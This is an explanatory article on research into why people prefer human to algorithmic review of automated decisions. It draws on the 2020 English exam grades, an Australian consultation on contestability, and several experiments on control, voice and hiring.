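# Why people prefer human review of algorithmic decisions: the research of Lyons, Miller and Velloso

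## Challenging an algorithm's decision, and who should hear the challenge

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person, such as a loan refusal or an exam grade, that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. People who think such a decision is wrong may ask for a review, which either a human or another computer system could carry out. When researchers ask, people generally say they want a human reviewer. Their reasons affect how schools, banks and government offices should run appeals.

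### The English exam grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic, and told Ofqual, the regulator of English qualifications, to produce grades without them. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and to rank the students. The teachers were generous, and their grades would have raised the share of A* grades (the highest) at A level, the exams on which English universities base most of their offers, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

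Ofqual therefore put a statistical model between the teachers and the results. For each school and subject, the model predicted how many students would get each grade. It started from the school's results in past years and adjusted for whether this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The teachers' ranking then settled who got what. Suppose the model predicted two A*s and five As for a chemistry class. The top two students in the ranking got the A*s and the next five got the As, even if the teacher had proposed four A*s. (Very small groups were an exception. There the teachers' own grades counted for more, because no model could predict the results reliably.)

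Results came out on 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Strong students at schools with weak past results were especially at risk of being downgraded, because the model predicted few top grades for schools that had rarely earned any. Ofqual knew this beforehand. In a written statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) estimated that the problem affected about 0.2% of young people's grades and explained that it could not tell in advance which of those grades should be changed. It had left corrections to human judgement on appeal. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), found that staff in all four UK countries had reviewed few individual grades before results day, and that the exam regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems.

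So a great deal rested on the appeals, and students could not make one themselves. Their schools could appeal for them on some grounds, so it is slightly too strong to say that students had no process for appealing at all, a common criticism that the Melbourne researchers discussed below repeated in Pursuit (2021), their university's magazine. Under the rules in Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020), a school could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data or passed on the wrong grade. It could also appeal if its past results were a poor guide to the present year, for example because a fire had disrupted one of the earlier years or a single-sex school had gone mixed. Nobody could appeal against the teacher's grade or the ranking, partly because moving one student up would push others down. A week before the results, Ofqual added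 unusually able students to its examples, but HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a commentary from a higher-education think tank, warned that most schools might still find the hurdle too high.

The arrangement lasted four days. On 17 August the government and Ofqual replaced the model's grades with the teachers' grades, except where the model's grade was higher. In the announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, conceded that the results contained more unfairness than an appeals process could reasonably resolve.

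Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later argued in a written statement to MPs that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because people will not trust a way of awarding grades that denies them "the ability to affect their fate" in a fair test. In oral evidence for the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Taylor added that students had lacked "the appropriate degree of agency". Taylor had an obvious interest in blaming the ministers' policy rather than Ofqual's model. But at the same hearing David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, reported more complaints about the switch to teachers' grades than about the original A-level results, many of them from students whose schools refused to discuss the grade any further. One MP's account is thin evidence, but it fits Taylor's explanation, because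 humans had chosen these grades and students who could do nothing about them were still angry.

Researchers call the students in this story *decision subjects*, the people whom a decision is about. *Contestability* is the ability of people to challenge a decision or the system that made it. An *appeal* is a request for a *review*, a second look at the decision by a person or an algorithm. Some of the 2020 appeals hardly needed a human, because an exam board that had used the wrong data could run the model again on the right data. But the able student at a weak school needed a person to weigh the evidence and decide that the general pattern did not hold.

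### What Australians asked for

Henrietta Lyons, Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso did their joint research at the University of Melbourne in human–computer interaction, the study of how people deal with computer systems. They ask what the people who have to challenge an algorithmic decision would consider a fair way to do it. Lyons had legal training and experience in Australian government departments, and this background shows in the early work. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) is modelled on Australian administrative law, the rules under which people challenge government decisions. It turns the main features of that law into questions for designers. One is whether a human or an algorithm should carry out a review, and whether an algorithm would simply return the same answer.

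The worry that an appeal will produce the same answer predates computers. In *Fair and Responsible AI*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021) cite earlier psychological work finding that people see an appeal to the original decision-maker as less fair than an appeal to a new one. Rerunning the same program seems like an extreme case of appealing to the original decision-maker, but using a different program isn't necessarily one.

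Their first large body of evidence came from a public consultation. In April 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper proposing eight voluntary principles for the ethical use of AI. The seventh, contestability, was that anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its use or output. More than 130 companies, universities, public bodies, associations and individuals sent written responses, and 116 of them let the government publish theirs. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the published responses. Lyons read all 116, then searched them for words such as "appeal", "redress" and "contest". Sixty-five contained at least one, and the passages around those words became the data. Lyons used thematic analysis, a standard method, to label each passage by its content, group the labels into themes and revise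 the themes while reading.

Some respondents treated contestability as a principle in its own right, and others as a means to fairness or accountability. They agreed much more about its purpose, which was to protect individuals against decision-makers who have more power and information. Most also pictured the procedure as the one that already exists for human decisions, with an internal review by the organisation and then perhaps an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court.

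In those older procedures the reviewer is always a person, and some respondents wanted to keep it that way. One technology consultant asserted a right to have a person make the final decision. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wanted human review even when a human had made the original decision with an AI system's help. But National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision may bring in bias and may not reach the same result twice, and other respondents mentioned tired or complacent reviewers and the large number of cases. Only a couple considered letting people contest a decision inside the AI system or with the help of another one.

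This is indirect evidence about decision subjects. Most of the respondents were writing about policy and had not just lost a loan or a university place. Lyons and colleagues do not report how many respondents asked for human review, and they acknowledge that the sample leans towards universities and companies and does not represent the public.

### "Humanity-fetishism"

Lyons and colleagues were uneasy about how readily the respondents preferred human review. They suggested that the responses showed a degree of "humanity-fetishism", treating human decision-makers as unique and special. Their concern was mostly that review designed for human errors may not suit algorithmic ones. Societies have learned over a long time how human officials make mistakes, and have built safeguards such as written criteria, training about bias, and panels in place of single judges. Algorithms can go wrong differently.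 A system may rely on a chance correlation in its training data, or be too complex for a reviewer to follow, and it can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. Few of the respondents asked whether a procedure for catching human errors would also catch these.

For four years, the Australian government used an automated system, widely known as robodebt, to match welfare payments against tax returns and raise debts where the two seemed to disagree. The government sent letters pressing people to prove that they did not owe the money, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but the government kept using the system and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action. The human reviewers could correct only the cases brought to them, so they could not help the many people who never appealed.

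Even in a single case, it is unclear what the human reviewer should do. Lyons and colleagues ask whether the reviewer should check the input data, examine how the algorithm works, or make a fresh decision, and under which rules. With the exam grades, a reviewer would have had little to review. Taylor told MPs that a student's claim to have deserved a B when the teacher had said C could not sensibly go to appeal, because there was no exam script or other independent work to settle it.

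None of this proves the respondents wrong. Lyons and colleagues accept that existing procedures may be the best ones. Other possible explanations they offer are that people like what is familiar and find it hard to imagine alternatives. They also list substantive reasons for preferring human review, including respect for human dignity and the need for someone outside the system to notice its faults. They add that an algorithmic reviewer would probably face the same objections as the algorithm that made the first decision.

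The word "fetishism" may also be unfair to the best argument on the other side, which appears in the article that Lyons and colleagues cite for the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgement in criminal trials on the ground that those who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A juror can think "that could have been me", which a machine could not do unless machines also stood trial. The argument does not depend on jurors making fewer mistakes than machines, so evidence about accuracy does not answer it.

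### Control, voice and algorithm aversion

Psychologists were studying what people want from a procedure long before algorithms were involved. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker reported experiments in which people compared ways of settling a dispute. Thibaut and Walker distinguished *process control*, which is influence over what the decision-maker hears, such as the choice of evidence and arguments, from *decision control*, which is power over the result. They found that people in a dispute would often leave the decision to a neutral third party so long as they kept control of their own case. An exam similarly leaves the grade to the examiner but lets the student write the script, whereas the students in 2020 had neither kind of control.

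A related term is *voice*, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker, whether or not it changes the result. There are two main accounts of why people value it. On the *instrumental* account, which Thibaut and Walker held, people want to be heard because it may get them a better result. On the *non-instrumental* account, they value a hearing mainly because it shows that someone in authority takes them seriously.

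The two accounts predict different results when speaking cannot change anything. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who could comment only afterwards still rated the procedure fairer than those who could not comment, which the instrumental account does not predict. Those who could comment beforehand rated it fairest. People seem to have both motives, and the practical question is how much each matters in a given setting.

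The accounts suggest different reasons for wanting a human reviewer. A student may think that a person, unlike a program, will listen to an explanation and be flexible. Or the student may feel that explaining themselves to a program does not count as being heard.

A third possibility is that people distrust algorithms. *Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human. The tendency is far from universal. In a survey described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, people picked the algorithm 52.2% of the time. But that survey was about who should make the initial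 decision, and someone who asks for a review has usually just received an unfavourable one from an algorithm. The term "aversion" also mostly describes the preference, without explaining whether people doubt the algorithm's accuracy, resent the algorithm, or see no way to influence it.

Some people want control more than others do, and that difference offers one way to test whether control is the reason. In 1979 Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published a questionnaire that treats *desire for control*, meaning how much someone wants to control the events in their life, as a personality trait. People rate on a seven-point scale how well each of twenty statements applies to them. A typical statement is "I enjoy making my own decisions". Agreeing with some others, such as "Others usually know what is best for me", lowers the score. The questionnaire measures how much control people want, not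 how much they believe they have, so someone who feels powerless can still score high.

If people ask for a human reviewer because they want control, then those who score high on this questionnaire should ask for one more often than those who score low. People who distrust computers for other reasons would not necessarily score high. With this test in mind, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, examined why people say they want a human reviewer, a question the Australian consultation had left open.

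## The 2023 study of desire for control

People who appeal want a better result than the one they already have. The theory that Lyons and colleagues put forward in 2023 starts from there and has four steps:

1. Decision subjects want a favourable result.
2. Control over the decision-making process gives them a better chance of getting one.
3. A human reviewer seems easier to influence than an algorithmic reviewer, and so seems to offer more control.
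4. Decision subjects therefore prefer human review.

This is an instrumental account, close to the one Thibaut and Walker gave for disputes between people. It describes process control, because the reviewer still makes the decision and the decision subject only tries to influence it.

Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan because their income fell for six months while they recovered from an operation. If a loan officer reviewed the refusal, the applicant could explain about the operation, offer a letter from an employer, and try another argument if the officer looked doubtful. The applicant could do none of this if a second program reviewed the same income figures.

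The theory assumes only that people think human reviewers are easier to influence than programs. The reviewers don't actually have to be easier to influence, kinder or more accurate. A simpler explanation is that people trust humans to get the answer right. The two explanations make different predictions about applicants who suspect that the bank was right to refuse them. An accurate reviewer would refuse them again, but one they could persuade might not. If people with weak cases want a human reviewer as much as people with strong cases do, influence explains the preference better than accuracy.

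The belief that humans are easier to influence probably varies a lot between people. A confident talker may expect to do well talking to a loan officer. Someone who has met prejudice before may expect the officer to react to their accent, and may prefer a program that cannot detect it. The belief should also depend on the program. People can't argue with a formula, but they might feel they could argue with a system that reads and answers a written explanation.

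### Desire for control and the choice of reviewer

Lyons and colleagues tested the theory in an online study. They found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. They also found that interaction with the reviewer was important because it "enables influence and ensures understanding".

People with a stronger desire for control leaned towards human review, which gives some support to the idea that they saw the human as the reviewer they could influence. They might instead have preferred a program that applies a known rule, because an applicant can predict its decisions and plan around them rather than depend on a stranger's judgement.

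The 2023 study gives only some support to the idea that a desire for control makes people prefer human review, because researchers cannot assign a personality trait at random. People who score high on the questionnaire differ from low scorers in other ways, and any of those differences might produce the preference. *Desire for Control and Conformity to a Perceived Norm* (Burger, 1987) lists several that researchers had found by then. For example, high scorers did better at achievement tasks and were more prone to depression when they could not control what happened to them. People who are used to their efforts succeeding may have good reason to feel confident in front of a human reviewer, however they feel about control.

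Even if the trait itself is responsible, it could work in several ways. High scorers in gambling experiments tended to overestimate how much control they had, so they may also overestimate their power to persuade a reviewer. They also put more effort into keeping control, so they may be more willing to work at persuading someone. Or they may find it more upsetting to face a program they cannot argue with, and so would want a human even if they expected to lose. Only the first two explanations fit the theory.

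Burger's own experiments make the last one hard to dismiss. In one, forty students used a scale from 1 to 100 to rate ten cartoons that earlier raters had found unfunny. Some rated the cartoons alone, while others first heard ratings averaging about 70 from three supposed fellow students who were working for the experimenter. Among students with a low desire for control, those who heard these ratings scored the cartoons about 30 points higher than those who rated alone. Among students with a high desire for control, the gap was about 12 points, too small to be statistically significant in a group of that size.

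In another experiment, 71 students read an editorial arguing that American universities should stop requiring athletes to meet academic standards. For half of them, the editorial included a survey in which most students agreed. Low scorers agreed with the editorial more when they saw the survey, and high scorers agreed with it less. Burger argues that high scorers felt pressured by the survey and resisted, to reassure themselves that their opinions were their own.

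High scorers in these experiments protected their independence even when judging how funny a cartoon was, with nothing to win. So the questionnaire measures a desire for control that exists even when there is no favourable result to gain, whereas according to the theory, people want control in order to get a favourable result. The correlation that Lyons and colleagues found is decent evidence that control has something to do with the preference for human review, but much weaker evidence about why people want that control.

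A more direct test would change how much influence people expect to have and see whether their choice of reviewer also changes. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments of roughly this kind, with 841 participants in all, on how people trade control against better results. They concern who should make a decision in the first place, rather than who should review it.

### Being heard when it is too late

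The finding about interaction comes closer to people's two motives. The theory predicts "enables influence," but "ensures understanding" is harder to place. An applicant may want the reviewer to understand about the operation because a reviewer who understands will approve the loan, in which case understanding is a means to influence. But people also want others to understand them even when it won't change anything.

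The students in the 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley valued a say in their work goal even when it came too late to change anything. The students also reported how much control they felt they had, and this accounted for only part of the benefit of having a say. Robert Folger had similarly found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even though it did not improve their results.

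This suggests that, in an appeal, the loan applicant would benefit from talking to a human who had no power to reverse the refusal. The four-step theory does not explain that benefit, since it gives people no reason to influence a reviewer who cannot change the result. Lyons and colleagues' finding about understanding is compatible with it, so their evidence is broader than their theory. However, the finding does not show how much people would still want understanding if they knew that it could not help them.

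The 1990 result has limits. Lind and colleagues asked students how fair a procedure was, and people can think a procedure is fair without choosing it. A work goal in a laboratory also matters less than a loan or a university place. When more is at stake, people may care only about the outcome, or they may feel more insulted if they don't get a hearing.

*When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found in two laboratory studies that people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority handling their grievance. This is consistent with people caring whether the authority is a person or a program, but it does not show whether they would care because of influence or because of respect.

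### An attempt to separate the two accounts

A recent experiment on hiring approached the same question differently. If people value an appeal because it can correct mistakes, they should value it more when there are more mistakes. If a screening system wrongly rejected 10 out of 100 qualified applicants, an appeal that always worked would rescue all 10. If the system wrongly rejected 30, the same appeal would rescue three times as many people, so it should be worth about three times as much.

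Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Eight times, 1,919 people looking for work in the United States chose which of two hiring systems they would rather be judged by. The systems differed in who made the decision and in whether they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

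| Feature added to a hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
| --- | --- |
| A human makes the decision, with AI help | 27.2 percentage points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance by 28.5 percentage points, so these job seekers valued having a human in charge of the decision about as much as avoiding two thirds of the mistakes.

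The value of the appeal hardly changed as the error rate rose. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to count a change of less than five percentage points in either direction as negligible. The appeal passed that test, and would have passed with a limit of three points. This is stronger evidence than the usual failure to find a difference, which may only mean that the sample was too small. The bias audit and the option of a human evaluation from the start also passed the five-point test.

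The value of having a human decide was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20%, and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted the human to catch errors, the value should have risen with the error rate. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that it falls, because that result depends on which statistical model they use.

The experiment does not refute the theory of Lyons and colleagues, because people can want influence over a decision without wanting a mistake corrected. Most people who apply for jobs are rejected, usually because someone else was better, and a second chance to persuade somebody is useful to them whether or not the first decision was a mistake. An applicant who thinks like this might value an appeal about equally at every error rate. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the view that people want appeals for the sake of accuracy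 than against the view that they want influence.

Another result counts slightly against the influence view. If a human matters mainly as someone to persuade, a second human should be less valuable when the process already includes one. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this. The appeal was worth about 2.5 points more when a human was already making the decision, although that difference also disappeared under a different statistical model. The job seekers may have assumed that they could talk to the human who heard their appeal but not to the one who made the first decision. They read in the survey only that a human review was available, and had to imagine how it would work.

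Wang and colleagues mention other reasons the flat result could be misleading. People may have assumed that a company with a very inaccurate system would also run a useless appeals process, which would cancel out the greater need for appeals. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals required no time or effort from the applicant. Every appeal in the survey went to a human, so the experiment measured how much people value human review but not how they would have felt about algorithmic review.

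### Accuracy, individual circumstances and dignity

In their 2021 analysis of the Australian consultation, Lyons and colleagues had suggested other reasons for the preference. One was that people may not trust algorithmic decisions and may want a human to check them for errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether people think humans are more accurate. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to a human's when the two were equally accurate and participants had to hand over the decision entirely. But *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged assessments by an algorithm to be less fair than identical assessments by a human.

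These results are compatible, since taking advice from an algorithm differs from judging whether its assessments are fair. An appeal against a loan refusal seems closer to judging fairness. Still, Sele and Chugunova's result makes it hard to believe that people are generally convinced that humans do better than algorithms.

The way researchers describe the options also affects which one people prefer. In an interview quoted in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), Schaap complains that earlier studies often biased the choice, for example by offering people either a doctor with empathy or a robot that was good at mathematics. When Schaap's team described humans and computers in the same terms, people chose whichever gave them the greatest benefit or the most control. This supports the first half of Lyons and colleagues' theory, that people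 want favourable results and control. It also implies that the preference for humans could weaken if an algorithmic reviewer offered as much benefit and control as a human one.

A different explanation is that people want someone to look at their particular circumstances. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, note that earlier researchers have offered both this and the ease of persuading humans as reasons for the preference. The two are difficult to separate, because the applicant who tells the loan officer about the operation is both drawing attention to individual circumstances and trying to influence the decision. However, an applicant who only wanted individual attention might be satisfied if a human read the whole file carefully without speaking to them, while one who wanted influence would ask for a meeting. Lyons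 and colleagues' finding that interaction matters therefore favours influence, but only slightly, since people may also want to interact because they doubt that anyone can understand their situation from a file.

Yurrita and colleagues also studied how people judge human decision-makers. They interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday homes, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city looked for illegal holiday rentals using either a fully automated system or a human and an AI system together. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (roughly, whether it meant well by them) and integrity (whether it kept to acceptable principles). They rated the human and AI system together more favourably on all three. They also found that arrangement fairer, and the ratings of ability and integrity, but not benevolence, seemed to explain why.

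At first sight this is bad for the influence theory. Someone hoping to talk a reviewer round would presumably care whether the reviewer meant well, and might prefer one whose principles were not too firm. But the participants were rating fairness, and people can think that an easily swayed official is unfair in general while hoping for exactly that official in their own case. A study of fairness ratings would miss this motive even if it were common. (The analysis is also correlational at the step that matters here, because the researchers could assign participants to a scenario but not to an opinion of the decision-maker's integrity.)

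The remaining explanation is dignity, the idea that a person should not have an important matter in their life settled without another person considering it. This would explain why the job seekers valued human involvement and appeals at every error rate, and why the students in the 1990 experiment valued speaking even when it was too late to affect the decision. But Wang and colleagues point out that a general distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

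It is less obvious why dignity would matter more to people with a high desire for control, as it would have to in order to explain the result Lyons and colleagues found. Perhaps such people feel the indignity more sharply. The simplest reading is that control is one of several reasons for wanting a human reviewer, and that how much it contributes is unknown. An experiment could estimate this by offering people a choice between a human who will listen but cannot change the result and a program that accepts written arguments and can change it. People who want influence should choose the program, and people who want another person to consider their case should choose the human.

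## Other experiments on reviewers, interaction and control

Human review usually comes with other features. Someone who asks a bank to have a person review a refusal may also get a conversation, a new decision and a longer wait. An applicant who says they want a human may therefore mostly want the conversation. Conjoint experiments can separate the effects of these features because they combine them at random.

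### How a conjoint experiment works

The job-seeker experiment by Wang and colleagues included a choice between two systems. In System A, an AI system decided alone, wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In System B, an AI system made suggestions, a human decided, and applicants got an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected about 30% of qualified applicants. Both systems let applicants ask for a human from the start and for a human review after a rejection. Neither had a bias audit.

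The researchers can learn very little from a single choice, because someone who picks B might want the human, the explanation or both. But a computer drew the features at random for each of the 30,704 systems that the job seekers saw, so the systems with an appeal were otherwise much like those without one. People chose the systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and those without one 42.3% of the time. The difference of 15.6 percentage points is the effect of the appeal, averaged over all the combinations in which it appeared.

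Having a human decision-maker affected job seekers' choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Wang and colleagues warn that these effects are not rates of exchange, so the result does not show that job seekers would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants in return for a human.

One problem is that an average mixes how many people want something with how much they want it. Suppose 40 people out of 100 always choose the human, and the other 60 lean towards the program and choose the human only 45% of the time. The human then wins 67% of the choices, although most people prefer the program. This probably did not happen with the job seekers, since 77% of them chose systems with a human more often than systems without one. (With eight choices each, that figure is rough.)

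The effects also depend on the range of options the survey offered. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 20% moved choices by about 14 points. If the survey had offered only those two error rates, a human decision-maker would have looked about twice as important as accuracy.

### Choosing between reviews

The range of options matters for interpreting *What's the appeal?* (2022), an earlier conjoint experiment by Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso of the Melbourne group. Participants chose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's refusal of a loan, which differed in who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. When they explained what made a review fair, they mentioned a better chance of a favourable result, but also being properly understood and treated with dignity.

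Wang and colleagues summarise this experiment differently, saying that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to who carried it out. Both descriptions can be true, because people can prefer a human reviewer and still care more about other features of the review. But the ranking doesn't show that borrowers cared little about the reviewer, because the weight of speed in a conjoint experiment depends on the longest wait offered. Almost anyone would give up a preferred reviewer to avoid a long enough delay.

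If people want a human reviewer partly because they can talk to one, a human should appeal to them less once the survey states separately whether they can take part in the review. The 2022 experiment stated this separately, while many of the job seekers may have assumed that a human would talk to them. This could help explain why having a human reviewer mattered so much to the job seekers and apparently less to the borrowers, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

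In 2025 Lyons, Miller and Velloso ran another conjoint experiment, this time about university admissions, in which people judged reviews from eight perspectives. The reviews varied in five features. People preferred low-cost reviews by a human who decided the case afresh and whom they could speak to.

The instrumental account would predict this preference for a fresh decision. A reviewer who only checks whether the program ran properly can't do much for a rejected applicant whose data were correct, while one who starts again can take into account anything the applicant says. But the preference would also make sense for people who wanted an accurate decision, or who wanted another person to consider their case properly.

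The perspective from which people judged made little difference. This counts slightly against a theory that starts from people's wish for a favourable result, since what someone stands to gain from an easily influenced reviewer should depend on their position. A person competing for the same university place, for example, would have reason to want a reviewer whom nobody could sway. However, asking people to imagine a position is a weak way to give them its interests. They may have always answered as the person they could most easily imagine being, probably the rejected applicant.

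### Humans who decide and humans who supervise

The job seekers saw two kinds of human involvement. In one, the AI system made suggestions about the applicants and a human decided. In the other, the AI system screened the applicants first, and a human decided only among those who passed.

If the AI system would reject an applicant, a human still sees the application under the first arrangement and might disagree with the suggestion, but no human sees it under the second. Someone who wanted a human to correct errors, or a human they could persuade, should therefore strongly prefer the first. The job seekers preferred it only slightly. Compared with an AI system deciding alone, the first arrangement raised the chance that they chose a system by 28.7 percentage points, 3 more than the 25.7 points for the arrangement in which the AI system screened first.

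The gap between the two also did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common, changing by about half a point between the lowest and highest error rates. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and respondents may not have worked out from a few words on a screen who would see which applications. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want a human mainly because the human could change their own result. Respondents seem to have reacted to the presence of a human decision-maker almost regardless of whether that person would look at their application.

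A human who only supervises may have much less effect. In a 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita, Murray-Rust, Tintarev, Bozzon and others gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied the explanations, the human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own result differs because their survey specified who decided, while the loan scenario added someone to supervise. Another possible reason is that the loan experiment measured ratings of fairness, and a feature that barely changes a rating might still affect which of two similar systems people choose.

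Human involvement was also the only feature to fail Wang and colleagues' test of whether a feature's value stayed within five points as errors increased. Its value fell by an estimated 4.6 points, but the plausible range was 2.5 to 6.7 points, which included falls of more than five.

If the fall is real, it may be because the error rate described the whole system, including any human in it. A human in charge of a system with a 30% error rate was therefore visibly failing to catch the errors. But an appeal comes after the rejection and could still correct it.

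Inattention is unlikely to explain why the value of the appeal stayed flat, because 92% of respondents later identified the error rate as something that had varied, and it strongly affected their choices. Unfamiliarity with AI systems does not seem to explain the preference for humans either. About three quarters of respondents said an AI system had evaluated them before, and they valued human involvement almost as much as the others did (26.9 points against 28.2).

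So the steady value of the appeal is still evidence against error correction and consistent with the influence theory. But every appeal went to a human, so the 15.6 points might be the value of human review or of any second review. Testing human and algorithmic appeals separately would show how much of the value depends on the human.

### Control without a human

If people prefer humans because humans seem to offer more control, the preference should shrink when an algorithm offers as much control and reverse when it offers more.

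Gabi Schaap, Tibor Bosse and Paul Hendriks Vettehen have tested something close to this. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* they followed up their earlier finding about benefits and control, from *The ABC of algorithmic aversion* (2023), which had 1,192 participants, with experiments that varied the two independently for each option. (The article gives a total of 841 participants, although the three samples it describes add up to 631.)

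In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each offered an estimated return of either 3% or 21%, and either invested the money automatically or made a recommendation and left the final decision to the participant. The second experiment used the same options but gave participants a real £1 to invest. In the third, the expert or the algorithm picked someone for the participant to date, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%, and the participant either did or did not have the final decision.

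Participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how many points the average answer moved towards the algorithm when the algorithm offered more.

| Experiment | Better results from the algorithm | Final say when using the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined investment | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.0 | No significant effect |
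| Imagined date | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In the two investment experiments, people showed no significant overall preference for the human or the algorithm. In the dating experiment, they leaned slightly towards the human, averaging 3.5 on a scale where 4 is neutral and higher scores favour the algorithm. The average rose to 5.55 when they had the final say with the algorithm but not with the human, and fell to 2.22 when they had it only with the human.

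This is good evidence that people will choose an algorithm over a human to keep control, at least in matters of taste. It also suggests that control is worth having when people know something relevant that the decision-maker doesn't. Someone choosing a date knows things about their own taste that neither the expert nor the algorithm can know, so having the final say could improve the result. A veto is of little use to someone choosing between a 3% and a 21% return, because they want the higher return and know no more about shares than the expert does. A rejected applicant is in a similar position to the person choosing a date if the file leaves out something they know about their own circumstances.

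The result for the real £1 is only weak evidence that imagined choices are unreliable, because the two returns differed by just 18 pence and the "control" was a button to go ahead with the investment or withdraw from it. The result does not show that people stop caring about control whenever the stakes are real.

A more serious difficulty is that these experiments are about decision control. The participants could overrule the expert or the algorithm, whereas someone who appeals against a loan refusal can only argue their case to a reviewer, who then decides. The expert and the algorithm were also working for the participants, while a reviewer judges the person appealing. The experiments show that people do not need a human to feel in control, but not that they would feel able to influence an algorithm that was judging them.

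Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. They remained more willing even when they could adjust the forecasts too little to improve them much. People who cared only about results should have had little interest in such a small adjustment, so the finding fits better with wanting control for its own sake, as some of Burger's experiments also suggested.

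### Lying to a human and to a machine

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) tested whether people think humans are easier to sway by giving 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany a reason to deceive a human. Each student drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn, looked at it privately and reported the number on a computer. One student in each session won €15 times the number they had reported, so it paid to exaggerate. Without telling the students, the researchers had filled the urn almost entirely with 2s, which let them see who was lying and by how much.

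An auditor then handled the winner's report, and was more likely to check the card if the reported number was higher. If the card did not match, the winner might still get the full prize, but a bigger lie made a penalty more likely. Overall, each step of exaggeration added 10 percentage points to the chance of a penalty. A student who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 had a 60% chance of winning €90 and a 40% chance of getting only €15, an average of €60, compared with €30 for telling the truth.

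Some students had the experimenter as auditor, who drew numbered balls from an urn, and others had a computer program that followed the same rules. In each group, some students knew the rules, while the rest knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

When the students knew the rules, the kind of auditor made almost no difference. About half of them lied, by an average of 2.3 steps to the human and 2.4 to the machine. This makes sense, because a human who has to follow the draw of a ball cannot be lenient.

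The influence theory is more relevant when the rules are hidden, because a human auditor might then let a lie pass. If students had counted on that, they should have told bigger lies to the human. Instead, those who lied exaggerated by 3.7 steps to the machine and 3.1 to the human, where 4 was the most that someone with a 2 could manage. Of all the students facing the machine under hidden rules, 47% claimed a 6, compared with 21% of those facing the human. (The proportion who lied at all did not differ significantly between the groups.)

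Yet large majorities of students in every group said that humans have more discretion and make more mistakes. Protte and Mir Djawadi found that the belief about discretion had no significant effect on how much students exaggerated. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the analysis covered only the 82 students who had lied, and very few of them disagreed that the human had more discretion.

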